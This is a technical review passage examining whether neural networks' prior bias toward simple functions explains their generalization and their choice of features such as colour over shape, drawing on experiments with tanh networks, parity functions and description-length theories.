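The bias of random networks towards simple functions may not be why trained networks generalize. One way to test this is to change the bias and see whether generalization changes too. ReLU networks are unsuitable for this test because P(f) barely depends on how widely the initial weights vary. The 2025 *Nature Communications* version of Mingard and colleagues' paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, instead uses tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1.

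If the weights of a deep tanh network vary widely enough, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, until even similar inputs get unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. Mingard and colleagues show that with unlimited width, depth and spread of the weights, each output is like an independent coin toss, so every function is equally likely and the simplicity bias disappears.

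The 2025 paper used networks with ten hidden layers of 40 units and varied the standard deviation of the initial weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8. The prior closely resembles that of a ReLU network at σ_w = 1, but its bias towards simple functions is considerably weaker at σ_w = 8.

The researchers then chose target functions of varying complexity. For each target, they trained a network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got them all right, then tested it on the other 64. They did this 1,000 times per target, with new random weights each time. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random gets half of the test inputs wrong on average.

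On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 1 made far fewer test errors than the one with σ_w = 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on the most complex ones. As expected, the function that the σ_w = 1 network learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network usually learned functions more complex than the target.

A preference for simplicity cannot help on every target. By a no-free-lunch theorem, every learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average across all 2¹²⁸ possible targets. The explanation therefore needs a second premise, that the functions people want networks to learn are simple. As some indirect support, Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that images of handwritten digits vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, although each image has 784 pixels. But these estimates describe how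 much the images vary, not the description length of the rule that labels them.

Changing σ_w changes both the prior and the function at which training starts. A network with σ_w = 8 starts at a complex function, and Mingard and colleagues note that such networks did not reach low-complexity functions during training in a smaller experiment with five inputs. The poor test results of the σ_w = 8 network may therefore be due more to where gradient descent starts than to which interpolants have the highest P(f).

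### Why the strength of the bias matters

Even the network with σ_w = 8 strongly favours simple functions. The 2025 paper estimates that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The network still generalizes badly because complex functions are so numerous, with about 2^K functions of complexity K.

If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, because each new level of complexity has twice as many functions, each half as likely. If the bias is slightly weaker, the total probability of the functions at each level rises with complexity. The table compares these totals, in arbitrary units, for two strengths of bias.

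| Complexity K | Number of functions | Total if P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K) | Total if P(f) is proportional to 2^(−0.8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10⁶ | 1 | 16 |
| 40 | about 10¹² | 1 | 256 |
| 80 | about 10²⁴ | 1 | 65,536 |
| 120 | about 10³⁶ | 1 | 16.8 million |

In the last column, any one function of complexity 20 is still about 10²⁴ times as likely as any one function of complexity 120. But a random network is about a million times more likely to compute some function of complexity 120 than some function of complexity 20.

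To see which case applies to real networks, the researchers measured P(K), the total probability of all functions with complexity K, by sampling 100 million random weight settings. P(K) was nearly flat for σ_w = 1 but rose steeply towards high complexity for σ_w = 8.

A flat P(K) makes simple targets easy to learn. Suppose the probability is spread evenly over 128 levels of complexity. Each level gets 1/128, so each of the roughly 2³⁰ functions at level 30 has a probability of about 2^(−37). Functions unrelated to the target have a 2^(−64) chance of matching 64 training labels, so those that remain after training have a total probability of about 2^(−64). A target of complexity 30 is about 130 million times as likely as all of them combined. Only functions that resemble the target are likely enough to be learned in its place. For a learner with no bias, the target is one of 2⁶⁴ equally likely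 functions that fit the training labels.

Another test in the 2025 paper limited complexity directly. The researchers trained on 100 of the 128 inputs and discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a chosen maximum. For the unbiased learner, test error grew steadily as they raised the maximum above the target's complexity. For the σ_w = 1 network, test error hardly changed, because that network almost never produced the complex functions that the limit would have removed. In 10,000 samples, the σ_w = 1 network found no solutions with a complexity above about 70, and the σ_w = 8 network found none below about 70.

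The paper's abstract says that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions, but the data support a more modest claim. P(K) is only nearly flat, and its shape depends on the complexity measure, although Mingard and colleagues found the same broad contrast between the two networks with two other measures. They also showed that a weaker bias is worse, but could not test whether a much stronger one would be better or worse, because they could not make the bias much stronger than it is at σ_w = 1.

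### Does gradient training follow the prior?

The link from random networks to trained ones is the assumption that SGD samples roughly evenly from the weight settings that fit the data. Training would then find each interpolant about as often as drawing weights at random until a network fits. Bayes' rule gives the probability of finding f by such random sampling, given a training set S:

P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S) if f fits every example in S, and 0 otherwise

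P(S) is the total prior probability of all the interpolants, so dividing by it doesn't change the ratios between their probabilities. If one interpolant is 100 times as probable as another before training, gradient descent should find it about 100 times as often.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on individual functions. They trained the small seven-input network many times on sets of 118 inputs, which left ten outputs undetermined, so 1,024 functions fit each set. They compared how often training found each function with an estimate of its probability under random sampling, and the two agreed closely, with some scatter.

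Valle Pérez and colleagues used two variants of SGD because ordinary SGD often failed to fit all the training examples. One variant, adversarial SGD, trains more often on the examples that the network currently gets wrong. They also estimated the random-sampling probabilities with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of an infinitely wide network. These estimates agreed closely with the SGD results when the standard deviation of the weights was 10, but considerably less well when it was 1. They described the result as promising and said that the question needed much more work.

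*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, made a larger comparison in 2021. According to Mingard and colleagues' later preprint, it covered fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on images of digits and clothing and on film reviews. With typical training settings, the two sets of probabilities were similar to a first approximation.

The 2025 paper tested a coarser prediction, namely how complex the learned functions would be. A function that gets a fraction ε of all inputs wrong fits m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For each level of complexity, the researchers took the five functions closest to the target, averaged this probability over them, and multiplied the result by P(K) from random networks:

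P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

Although nothing in this formula comes from training, it predicted fairly well how often trained networks would end up at each level of complexity. This held for several targets and training-set sizes, and for both σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. Using one function or 50 instead of five made little difference. This is good evidence that the prior strongly influences the complexity of the function a network learns. It is weaker evidence about which function the network learns, because training could systematically favour some functions over others of the same complexity without making the prediction less accurate.

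All the comparisons in the 2025 paper also end when the network first gets every training example right. According to the theories of training, the weights keep changing after that point, and the network's reliance on its features may change with them. The choice of optimiser can matter too. SGD and Muon reached different solutions in Dragutinović and colleagues' experiment with digits and bright pixels, which is hard to explain with a prior that doesn't depend on the optimiser.

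The researchers offer the prior as an explanation only of why large networks generalize at all, not of why one good network does better than another. They accept that SGD may add useful biases of its own. In particular, it probably helps networks learn new internal features, which the Gaussian-process model cannot do.

### Larger networks and images

For real images, the number of possible functions is far too large to count how often each one comes up. The evidence is therefore less direct. Valle Pérez and colleagues used the Gaussian process to estimate P(S), the probability that a random network would give every training image its correct label. A theorem from learning theory (a PAC-Bayes bound) then limits the average test error of a learner that samples interpolants in proportion to P(f). Leaving out some small terms, the limit for m training examples is about

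error ≲ ln(1/P(S))/m

They trained two kinds of networks on 10,000 images from each of three datasets. They merged the ten classes into two, so guessing gives an error of 50%.

| Dataset | Convolutional network: error | Convolutional network: limit | Fully connected network: error | Fully connected network: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
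| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The limits rank the datasets correctly and rise with the proportion of random labels. But they are well above the actual errors, and for photographs they are at best barely better than guessing. The theorem assumes that training samples interpolants in proportion to P(f), and Valle Pérez and colleagues found a reason to doubt this. The weights of their trained networks had a variance about ten times smaller than the Gaussian process assumed, and using the smaller value raised the limits above 50%. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that SGD may favour better solutions than the prior alone would.

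The 2025 paper repeated the variable-bias experiment on images, using small training sets of 1,000 digits or 5,000 photographs. Test error again rose as σ_w or the number of layers increased. Lempel-Ziv compression was not practical here, so the researchers measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, the share of images for which a small change to the input can change the label. This ratio measures how crowded the decision boundaries are. A function with few boundaries near the data often has a short description, but not always. Mingard and colleagues say they know of no study that compares such complexity measures on these image datasets. They also could not calculate the probabilities needed to predict the outcome of training, so their argument that the same principle applies to images depends on the similarity to the seven-input results.

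## Does a bias towards simple functions explain the choice of feature?

A network might rely on colour because "label by colour" is a simpler function of the pixels than "label by shape". If simple functions fill more of the space of weights, training would find the colour rule more often. Scimeca and colleagues argue for this explanation, and Marty and colleagues for a version that also accounts for the amount of training data. The evidence suggests that the prior over functions affects which feature a network uses. It is less clear that Kolmogorov complexity is the reason, because both papers measure a feature's complexity by how hard it is for a network to learn.

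### From simple functions to simple features

Take the training set S of red squares and blue circles. The colour rule and the shape rule both fit it, so both are interpolants. If training finds interpolants in proportion to their prior probability P(f), the odds between the two rules are the same after training as before:

P(colour rule | S) / P(shape rule | S) = P(colour rule) / P(shape rule)

The bound on P(f) then brings in complexity. If both rules lie close to the bound, the odds are about

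2^(a × [K(shape rule) − K(colour rule)])

If a = 1 and the colour rule is 20 bits shorter than the shape rule, training should find the colour rule about a million times as often.

The first formula assumes that gradient descent finds each interpolant about as often as random sampling would, which the evidence supports only roughly. The second assumes that the probabilities of both rules are close to the bound. If the colour rule's probability were far below the bound, it could be less likely than the other rule despite being simpler. The rival explanation, gradient starvation, doesn't depend on either assumption.

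The odds also compare only two of the functions that fit the training data. A network could classify some red circles and blue squares by colour and others by shape. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 such images, and the pure colour and shape rules give only two of them. A preference for simple functions makes each irregular mixture unlikely, but it does not rule out regular ones such as "red or square".

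The single unit with random weights from the previous section shows how the argument works and where it can go wrong. Three of the unit's six functions fit the training set. Among the random units that fit, the table gives the share that compute each function, first with colour and shape inputs that are both 0 or 1, and then with a colour input of 0 or 3.

| Function | Same scale | Colour three times as large |
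|---|---|---|
| c or s | 50% | 50% |
| c | 25% | 40% |
| s | 25% | 10% |

When the colour and shape inputs have the same scale, the colour rule and the shape rule are equally likely, and half of the units combine colour and shape. Enlarging the colour input makes the colour rule about four times as likely as the shape rule, because colour then outweighs shape for more of the possible weights. But the two rules are still about equally short, since each reads a single input.

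So one feature can take up more of the space of weights than another because it is more available, even if the two have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity. The prior might then explain the choice of feature even where complexity doesn't. This matters for images, where an object's size affects its availability but hardly changes its complexity.

### Inputs where the features disagree

The derivation treats the colour rule and the shape rule as different functions, but whether they differ depends on which inputs are included. In the image experiments of Mingard and colleagues, a function is the list of labels that a network gives to a set of training and test images, all from the same distribution. If that distribution contains only red squares and blue circles, the two rules give identical lists, so they are one function with one probability. That probability does not show how many of the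 networks use colour and how many use shape.

The single unit has the same ambiguity. When the list of inputs contains only red squares and blue circles, "c", "s" and "c or s" are the same function, which has a probability of 1/2. They become three different functions, with probabilities of 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4 respectively, only when the list also includes red circles and blue squares.

This definition suits Mingard and colleagues' aim of explaining why networks do well on ordinary test data. But because of it, we cannot learn from their image results which of two matching features a network will choose.

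Their experiments with seven yes-or-no bits do define functions on all 128 possible inputs. However, the networks trained on a random half of those inputs, and any two bits disagree on about half of such a sample. So no bit could stand in for another throughout training in the way that colour stands in for shape.

To apply the argument to shortcuts, researchers have to add images where the features conflict and compare the rules on this larger set. They also have to measure the complexity of the labels given the images, rather than the complexity of the labels alone. In the seven-input experiments, compressing the list of labels worked because the inputs came in counting order, but photographs have no such order. If half of 1,000 shuffled photographs show red objects and half show square ones, the lists of colour and shape labels both look like 1,000 coin tosses. The colour rule is short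 only as a program that receives the pixels.

### Four cues that predict equally well

Scimeca and colleagues tested networks on images whose cues conflicted. They modelled their experiment on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out which property of the cards to sort by. In the training set, colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted which of three labels was correct. The test images covered every combination of these cues, so a network that follows one cue perfectly gets 100% when that cue defines the right answer and 33.3% when another one does.

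They trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer, each ten times from different starting weights. All three followed colour almost perfectly. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% on every other cue, so they ignored those cues. The ResNet-20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the experimenters left colour out, the networks followed size instead.

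A repeat of the experiment used photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the cues. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though this preference was much weaker than in the original experiment. None of the three accounted for all of the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images, so the networks were probably also using something that nobody had labelled.

To link these preferences to the space of weights, Scimeca and colleagues measured what they call basins of attraction. They trained a ResNet-20 on images where only one cue matched the label, so that it learned to follow that cue. They then moved its weights some distance in a random direction, retrained it on images where all the cues matched the label, and checked which cue it followed. The farther they could move the weights and still have the retrained network follow the original cue, the wider that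 cue's basin.

The table compares the results with their parameter counts, the proxy for each cue's complexity.

| Cue | Rank by preference | Rank by basin width | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | over 273,000 |

The order of the cues by complexity matches their order by preference exactly. Their order by basin width differs from both by one swap, because shape has a wider basin than size. This counts against the explanation, in which complexity affects preference through the share of weight space that each solution occupies. If basin width measures that share, it should follow complexity at least as closely as preference does. With only four cues, though, the match and the swap are both weak evidence.

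Basin width is also a poor measure of volume. In 100,000 dimensions, a ball with a 1% larger radius has over 10⁴⁰⁰ times the volume, so small errors in the width would make any comparison of volumes unreliable. The measurement also depends on gradient descent, which the prior leaves out. Training led back to colour even from distant starting points, but these are much like random weights, and it was already clear that training from random weights leads to colour.

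Two further measurements have similar limits. Scimeca and colleagues connected pairs of solutions by paths along which the network kept fitting the training set. On the path from colour to orientation, the network relied on colour until it was close to the orientation end. This suggests that colour solutions are more common, but a path covers only a tiny part of the space. They also found that the loss rose more gently around colour solutions than around orientation solutions. On the faces, however, it rose more steeply around gender solutions than around age solutions, even though networks tended to rely on gender.

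### What a parameter count measures

Scimeca and colleagues define a cue's complexity as the complexity of the simplest function that gives nearly all the right labels for it. On images where all four cues match, every cue has the same labels, so by this definition all four are equally complex. The estimates can differ only on images where the cues vary separately. A cue's complexity therefore depends on which inputs are used, as does whether two functions count as the same.

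The number of parameters is a loose proxy for Kolmogorov complexity. A network with a million weights is very simple if they are all zero. More importantly, Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A short program could find an object's orientation by rotating a template in a loop and keeping the best match. A ResNet-20 cannot repeat a step an unlimited number of times, so it may need separate weights to detect different orientations. This could explain why orientation needed more than 15 times as many parameters as shape, even if the shortest programs for the two are similar in length.

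The parameter count also depends on whether training succeeds. A smaller network might be able to represent a cue, but gradient descent might not find the weights. If gradient descent is slow to learn a cue, that cue will tend to need a wider network when it is the only one available, and networks will tend to learn easier cues instead when those are present. Parameter counts would then match networks' preferences whether or not simple functions fill more of the space of weights.

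The parameter counts can at best rank the cues; they can't stand in for K in the formula for the odds. The counts for colour and size differ by 3,400. If each extra parameter added one bit to K, with a = 1, the colour rule would be about 10¹⁰²³ times as likely as the size rule. The ResNet-20 would then have almost no chance of learning the size rule, and its partial use of size would need another explanation.

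Three very different architectures all preferred colour, which counts in favour of the explanation. Scimeca and colleagues take this as a sign that the preference depends on the cues and not on the network. But all three networks received the same pixels and learned by gradient descent, so a cue that is easy to extract from pixels could have an advantage in all three for reasons other than its Kolmogorov complexity.

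### When more data changes the feature

Features outside such experiments seldom predict equally well. The two-part description length that Marty and colleagues use covers this case. Suppose a colour model takes 200 bits to state and a shape model 2,000. The shape model then predicts every label, while the colour model leaves 0.3 bits per label to state, which corresponds to a rule that is right about 95% of the time. For N training examples, the totals are

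colour: 200 + 0.3N

shape: 2,000

They are equal when 0.3N = 1,800, which gives N = 6,000. The last column of the table shows the case where colour always matches the label.

| Training examples | Shape | Colour, 0.3 bits per label | Colour, always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 bits | 500 bits | 200 bits |
| 6,000 | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 200 bits |
| 20,000 | 2,000 bits | 6,200 bits | 200 bits |

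A learner that minimises the total should switch from colour to shape at 6,000 examples. If the two features predict the labels equally well, the total for colour stays 1,800 bits lower however much data there is, so the learner never switches.

The argument about interpolants leads to the same switch. An imperfect colour rule becomes an interpolant when its exceptions are added, as in "label by colour, except for these examples". Specifying which roughly 5% of the examples are exceptions takes about 0.3N bits for N examples, so the colour rule with its exceptions has a complexity of about 200 + 0.3N bits. It becomes more complex than the shape rule at the same 6,000 examples.

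To use this theory on real networks, Marty and colleagues need the cost of stating a model, which they estimate with *prequential coding*. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the images, the same untrained network and the same training procedure. The sender transmits the labels one at a time. Before each label, both train the network on the labels sent so far, and they use its predictions to encode the next one. Early labels are expensive because the network is still guessing. Later ones are cheaper, and once the receiver has all the labels, it can train the final model without any further message. The extra bits spent along the way are the cost of the model:

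L ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ p_final(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the probability the partly trained model assigns to the correct label yᵢ of image xᵢ, and p_final is the probability the finished model assigns to that label. If a network guesses on the first 200 yes-or-no labels and is always right afterwards, its model takes 200 bits to encode.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of coloured digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit always gave the right answer and the colour matched that answer 75% of the time. They estimated how complex each feature was by training networks on data where only that feature was informative. Then they trained small fully connected networks on the full data at many training-set sizes. Networks relied on colour when they had little data and on the digit when they had more. The switch happened at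 about the predicted training-set size, but it was gradual. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it includes only models that use separate sets of features.

In another version, the digit predicted the label correctly 85% of the time. Colour alone was useless, because half of the images used one colour code and half used the opposite code. A column of pixels at the edge of each image showed which code applied, with 50 different patterns for each code. A network that memorised the patterns could combine them with the colour and always get the right answer. Networks relied mainly on the digit at intermediate training-set sizes but switched to the patterns and colour when they had more data. If the digit is the core feature, then more data made the networks worse, because it overcame a preference for simple models that had kept them relying on the digit.

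Marty and colleagues repeated these tests with different levels of noise and different numbers of patterns. The correlation between the predicted and observed switch points was 0.976. Predictions that were all wrong by the same factor could correlate just as well, but the paper also reports that the predicted and observed sizes were close to equal. These results are much stronger evidence than a ranking of four cues.

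But the behaviour the theory predicts so well is not an effect of Kolmogorov complexity. Prequential coding gives a model a short code if the network needs few examples to learn it. The theory therefore predicts what a network does with several features from how quickly the same kind of network learns each one alone. This is useful, but it doesn't explain why colour is quick to learn.

Writing out the 100 random edge patterns of 32 pixels each takes 3,200 bits. If a short program had generated them, their Kolmogorov complexity would be much lower, but they would be just as hard to learn for a network that could not discover the program.

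The theory may also explain why networks ignored the slabs in the noisy experiment of Shah and colleagues, even though the same number of examples was enough to learn the slabs alone. The linear feature left one label in ten undetermined, so 40,000 examples left 4,000 bits to account for. Without that feature, all 40,000 labels were undetermined. If a slab model takes 10,000 bits more to state than a linear one, it saves more bits than it adds in the second case but not in the first. With the linear feature present, networks should then switch to the slabs at 100,000 examples. The 10,000 bits are only an illustration, since Shah and colleagues did not measure the difference in length between the two models, but it could be measured.

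We would expect something similar from gradient starvation. When the easy feature fails on more examples, memorising those examples becomes more difficult and learning the harder feature becomes more worthwhile. So a switch that depends on the amount of data does not show which of the two explanations is right. Marty and colleagues also tested only small networks on small images, because each cost estimate requires training many networks from scratch.

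### Changing the activation function

A better test of the prior is to change it while keeping the features the same. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues did this in *Neural Redshift* (2024) by changing the activation function. They first measured the complexity of the functions computed by networks with random weights, using Lempel-Ziv compression and two measures of how rapidly the output varies with the input. With ReLU activations, complexity was low at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, it rose sharply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. The preference for simple functions thus depends on the design of the network.

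They then tested which feature trained networks use. Each image had a handwritten digit next to a uniform grey band, which they call the colour. The network had to output a number between 0 and 1 that was proportional to both the digit and the brightness of the band. The band's brightness was random in 3% of the training images, so the digit was the slightly better predictor. To vary the prior, they multiplied the input to every activation function by a constant. Larger constants made random networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations more complex.

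The trained networks relied on the colour when the constant was small. Accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate constant, where random networks had medium complexity. Teney and colleagues conclude that a network learns the digit best when the complexity it is biased towards matches that of the digit task.

This is the most direct evidence that the prior affects the choice of feature, since the images and the optimiser stayed the same. But it doesn't completely separate the prior from training. The constant multiplies the gradients passing back through each layer as well as the signals passing forward, so it may also change how fast the network learns each feature. Teney and colleagues chose this method because changing the weights directly could have had side effects on the optimisation, but this method may have some too.

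In a preliminary experiment in the same paper, Teney and colleagues tested whether the prior matters only because it determines where training starts. They trained ReLU networks on rapidly varying waves and then on slower ones. The rapid variation persisted for a while but disappeared with enough further training, so the network's design mattered more in the long run than its starting function.

One could remove gradient descent by drawing random weights, keeping the networks that fit a training set where colour and shape always match, and checking which feature they follow on images where the two conflict. This would directly measure the odds in the first formula, but Scimeca and colleagues did not try it. According to Teney and colleagues, *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* by Chiang and colleagues found that random networks selected only for fitting the training data also did well on ordinary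 test data. Teney and colleagues add that the same procedure fails with a network designed to have no preference for slowly varying functions.

The following year, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues let an algorithm design the activation function. The algorithm repeatedly adjusted the function's curve at about 50 points and trained a new network with it, aiming to improve accuracy on validation images. The training images were again digits joined to photographs, and both halves matched the label. In the validation images only one half did. Depending on which half that was, the algorithm searched for a function that made networks use the digit or one that made them use the photograph.

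Ordinary ReLU networks relied on the digit alone and were at chance (10%) on the photographs. With the function designed for photographs, the same architecture relied much more on the photograph, but its accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on images where only the photograph was informative. This method needs validation data that reveal which feature is the core one. The search also selected for accuracy, not complexity. Teney and colleagues warn that a network's preferences involve more than simplicity, so the new function may have helped with photographs for some other reason.

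The preference for photographs also did not last. With enough training, the networks again relied mainly on the digits. Perhaps the new activation function never made the photograph rule the more probable one, and gradient descent only passed through it on the way to the digit rule. Or perhaps training moved the networks away from a rule that their prior favoured. Either way, the feature they used depended on how long they had trained, so the prior alone did not determine it.

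## When do the two senses give different predictions?

The two senses give different predictions when a network memorizes noisy labels, when a short rule is hard to learn, and when an experimenter makes a feature larger or brighter without changing the rule that uses it. They would always give the same prediction if networks learned their features because of a bias toward functions with short descriptions.

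### Memorized noise

In the noisy slab experiment, the linear feature gave no information about a tenth of the labels. The networks memorized most of those labels, although any of the slabs would have predicted all of them. This result fits the feature-level claim, because the networks used the simplest feature. The function-level claim's prediction depends on the relative lengths of two programs.

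A program for the slab rule has to recover the slab feature, which the random rotation has mixed into all 50 inputs. It needs 50 coefficients and six thresholds. Ten bits for each is precise enough, given the wide gaps between the bands, so the rule takes about 560 bits. The linear rule needs 50 coefficients and one threshold, or about 510 bits, but it also needs a list of memorized labels. The program can recognize the ambiguous examples, because their linear feature lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so it has to store only about one bit for each. For m training examples, the lengths are roughly

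slab rule: 560 bits

linear rule with memorized labels: 510 + 0.1m bits

The slab rule is shorter once there are more than 500 examples. With the 40,000 examples that Shah and colleagues used, the memorized labels add about 4,000 bits. These lengths are inferred from the experiment's design, since the paper does not measure description length. They also leave out the bits needed to discover a rule, which Marty and colleagues' prequential code includes. That number would be much higher for the slabs.

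A counting argument rules out the possibility that the networks computed some cleverer function that is also short. On new ambiguous examples, the networks were right only about half the time. A fixed function that does no better than this has a 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching 4,000 ambiguous training labels. There are fewer than 2³⁹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 3,900 bits, so the chance that any of them is this inaccurate on new examples and still matches all the training labels is below 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A network that fits every ambiguous training label but is right only half the time on new ones is therefore almost certain to compute a function of at least 3,900 bits.

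The real networks missed a few training labels, which lowers this minimum. The table assumes that all their training errors were on ambiguous examples.

| Hidden layers and units | Training accuracy | Ambiguous labels fitted | Minimum length of the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 100 | 98.4% | 3,360 of 4,000 | about 1,500 bits |
| 1 layer of 300 | 99.5% | 3,800 of 4,000 | about 2,900 bits |
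| 2 layers of 300 | 99.8% | 3,920 of 4,000 | about 3,400 bits |
| 2 layers of 100 | 99.9% | 3,960 of 4,000 | about 3,700 bits |

Shah and colleagues say the smallest network lacked the capacity to memorize everything. Even so, its function is more than twice as long as the slab rule. Every network in the table used the simpler feature and computed the more complex function.

The two senses conflict here only when the networks memorize the training labels that the linear rule gets wrong. With stronger weight decay, the networks learned only the linear rule, which is about 50 bits shorter than the slab rule, so both senses favour it. However, the function-level argument from the prior P(f) doesn't cover this case, because it compares only functions that fit every training label, and the linear rule gets about 2,000 wrong.

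The same counting argument limits what the prior can explain. However often random weights produce functions that guess on ambiguous examples, only about one part in 2³⁴⁰⁰ of those functions' total probability belongs to ones that fit as many labels as the networks with 99.8% training accuracy did. If SGD sampled functions in proportion to the prior, it would have found a slab rule, unless the slab rules had a probability below 2⁻³⁴⁰⁰. So either training departed from the prior, or random networks compute slab rules far less often than their length of 560 bits suggests.

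### Parity

Shah and colleagues note that slabs belong to a family of periodic functions that gradient-based methods fail to learn when there are many bands. They used slabs with only five or seven bands, which networks learn quickly. Parity functions are the best-known example of short rules that are hard for gradient-based methods to learn.

Parity is 1 if an odd number of inputs are ones and 0 if an even number are. For seven inputs, the list of outputs can be built by starting with 0 and repeatedly appending a flipped copy of the list so far, which gives 01, 0110, 01101001 and so on up to 128 bits. A program for this takes only a few words. But as the number of ones rises from 0 to k, the output changes at every step, so parity over k bits is like a slab feature with k + 1 bands. A boundary drawn along this count needs k linear pieces, while the length of the program grows only with the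 logarithm of k.

Often the learner also has to find out which bits matter. There are about ten billion ways to choose 10 bits out of 50, so it takes 34 bits to name one choice. The training examples contain enough information to find it. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, each example gives one linear equation in arithmetic that keeps track only of odd and even. Suppose there are three bits, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are 1 for the bits that count and 0 for the others. If the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0, then

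s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

The only solution is s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0 and s₃ = 1, so the label is the parity of the first and third bits. For 50 bits, a few more than 50 random examples are usually enough to leave only one solution.

Gradient descent follows averages over many examples rather than solving equations, and these averages contain almost no information about which bits matter. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess with nine of the ten bits right does no better than one with none right.

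Computer scientists study this problem with *statistical queries*. The learner never sees individual examples, but it can ask for the average of any quantity over the data and gets an answer that may be off by up to τ. Each answer can help to test only about 1/τ² of the candidate parities. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the resulting bound for a parity over k of n bits, where T is the number of queries:

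T/τ² ≥ Ω(nᵏ)

The Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor". With ten billion candidates and τ = 0.01, each query tests about 10,000 of them, so the learner needs about a million queries. Gradient descent can avoid the bound if its gradients are accurate enough and the network has a specially designed architecture, but the bound still applies when the gradients are less accurate.

This argument needs a large number of candidates, so it does not apply to the parity of all the input bits, which has only one candidate. That function can still be hard to learn. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer ReLU network does no better than guessing if its size and the number of training steps grow no faster than a power of the number of inputs, d. The theorem assumes that the starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution, that the gradients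 contain some noise, and that the loss decreases as the correlation between output and label increases.

If each hidden-layer weight instead starts at 1 or −1, a sufficiently wide network learns the function perfectly in a single step that changes only the output weights. When bits are written as 1 and −1, the sum in a hidden unit equals the number of bits minus twice the number of places where the input and the weights differ. With four bits, sums of 4, 0 and −4 mean an even number of differences, and sums of 2 and −2 mean an odd number. Each unit therefore sorts the inputs by parity before any training, and the output weights only have to combine the results. Weights drawn from a bell curve give nearly every input a different sum, and those sums have no such pattern.

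To prove the negative result, Abbe and colleagues compared the average gradient for the real labels, Γ_f, with the average gradient for coin-toss labels, Γ_r. Their measure is

GAL = E‖Γ_f − Γ_r‖²

where E averages over the random starting weights θ at which both gradients are computed. With bell-curve weights, this difference shrinks exponentially as d grows, so a small amount of noise hides it. In their experiments, they also perturbed the weights of 1 and −1 in several other ways, and the results support their view that this starting point is a special case. Setting some of the weights to zero did not help.

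The function's Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on the initial weights, so it cannot explain why one network learns the function and the other does not. Paren's networks did learn several parities.

### Simple functions that random weights rarely produce

Parity is consistent with the upper bound on P(f), which allows a simple function to have a very low probability. It is a problem only for the stronger claim that simpler functions are easier for networks to find.

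In *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) studied simple but improbable outputs of four maps that are not neural networks: a basic string-processing machine, economic time series converted to bits, the folding of RNA molecules, and random polynomial curves. All four had many simple outputs with probabilities far below the bound. For pairs of outputs, the researchers then predicted that the one with the lower complexity score would be more probable. The table shows how often they were right, where guessing would give 50%.

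| Map | Pairs produced by random inputs | Pairs picked evenly from the list of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| String-processing machine | 79% | 63% |
| Time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA folding | 78% | 71% |
| Polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

The last three figures in the right-hand column are probably a little too high, because the samples missed many rare outputs.

Random inputs give better results because they mostly produce outputs close to the bound, as *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) notes. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) showed that outputs far below the bound come only from simple inputs, and few inputs are simple. According to Alaskandarani and Dingle's summary of that work, outputs at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most 2^(−Δ+1), up to a constant factor.

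The bound therefore gives a good estimate of probability for functions that random weights produce, but not necessarily for functions that an experimenter chose, such as a slab rule or a parity. It may also give a poor estimate of the odds between a colour rule and a shape rule, because those were chosen in advance too.

The lower bound in Levin's theorem holds because a universal computer can run any program. A less powerful map may therefore have no easy way to produce some simple outputs. The single unit with random weights is an extreme case because it cannot compute "exactly one of c and s" or even "c and s". Both functions have probability zero, although each is only one operation long.

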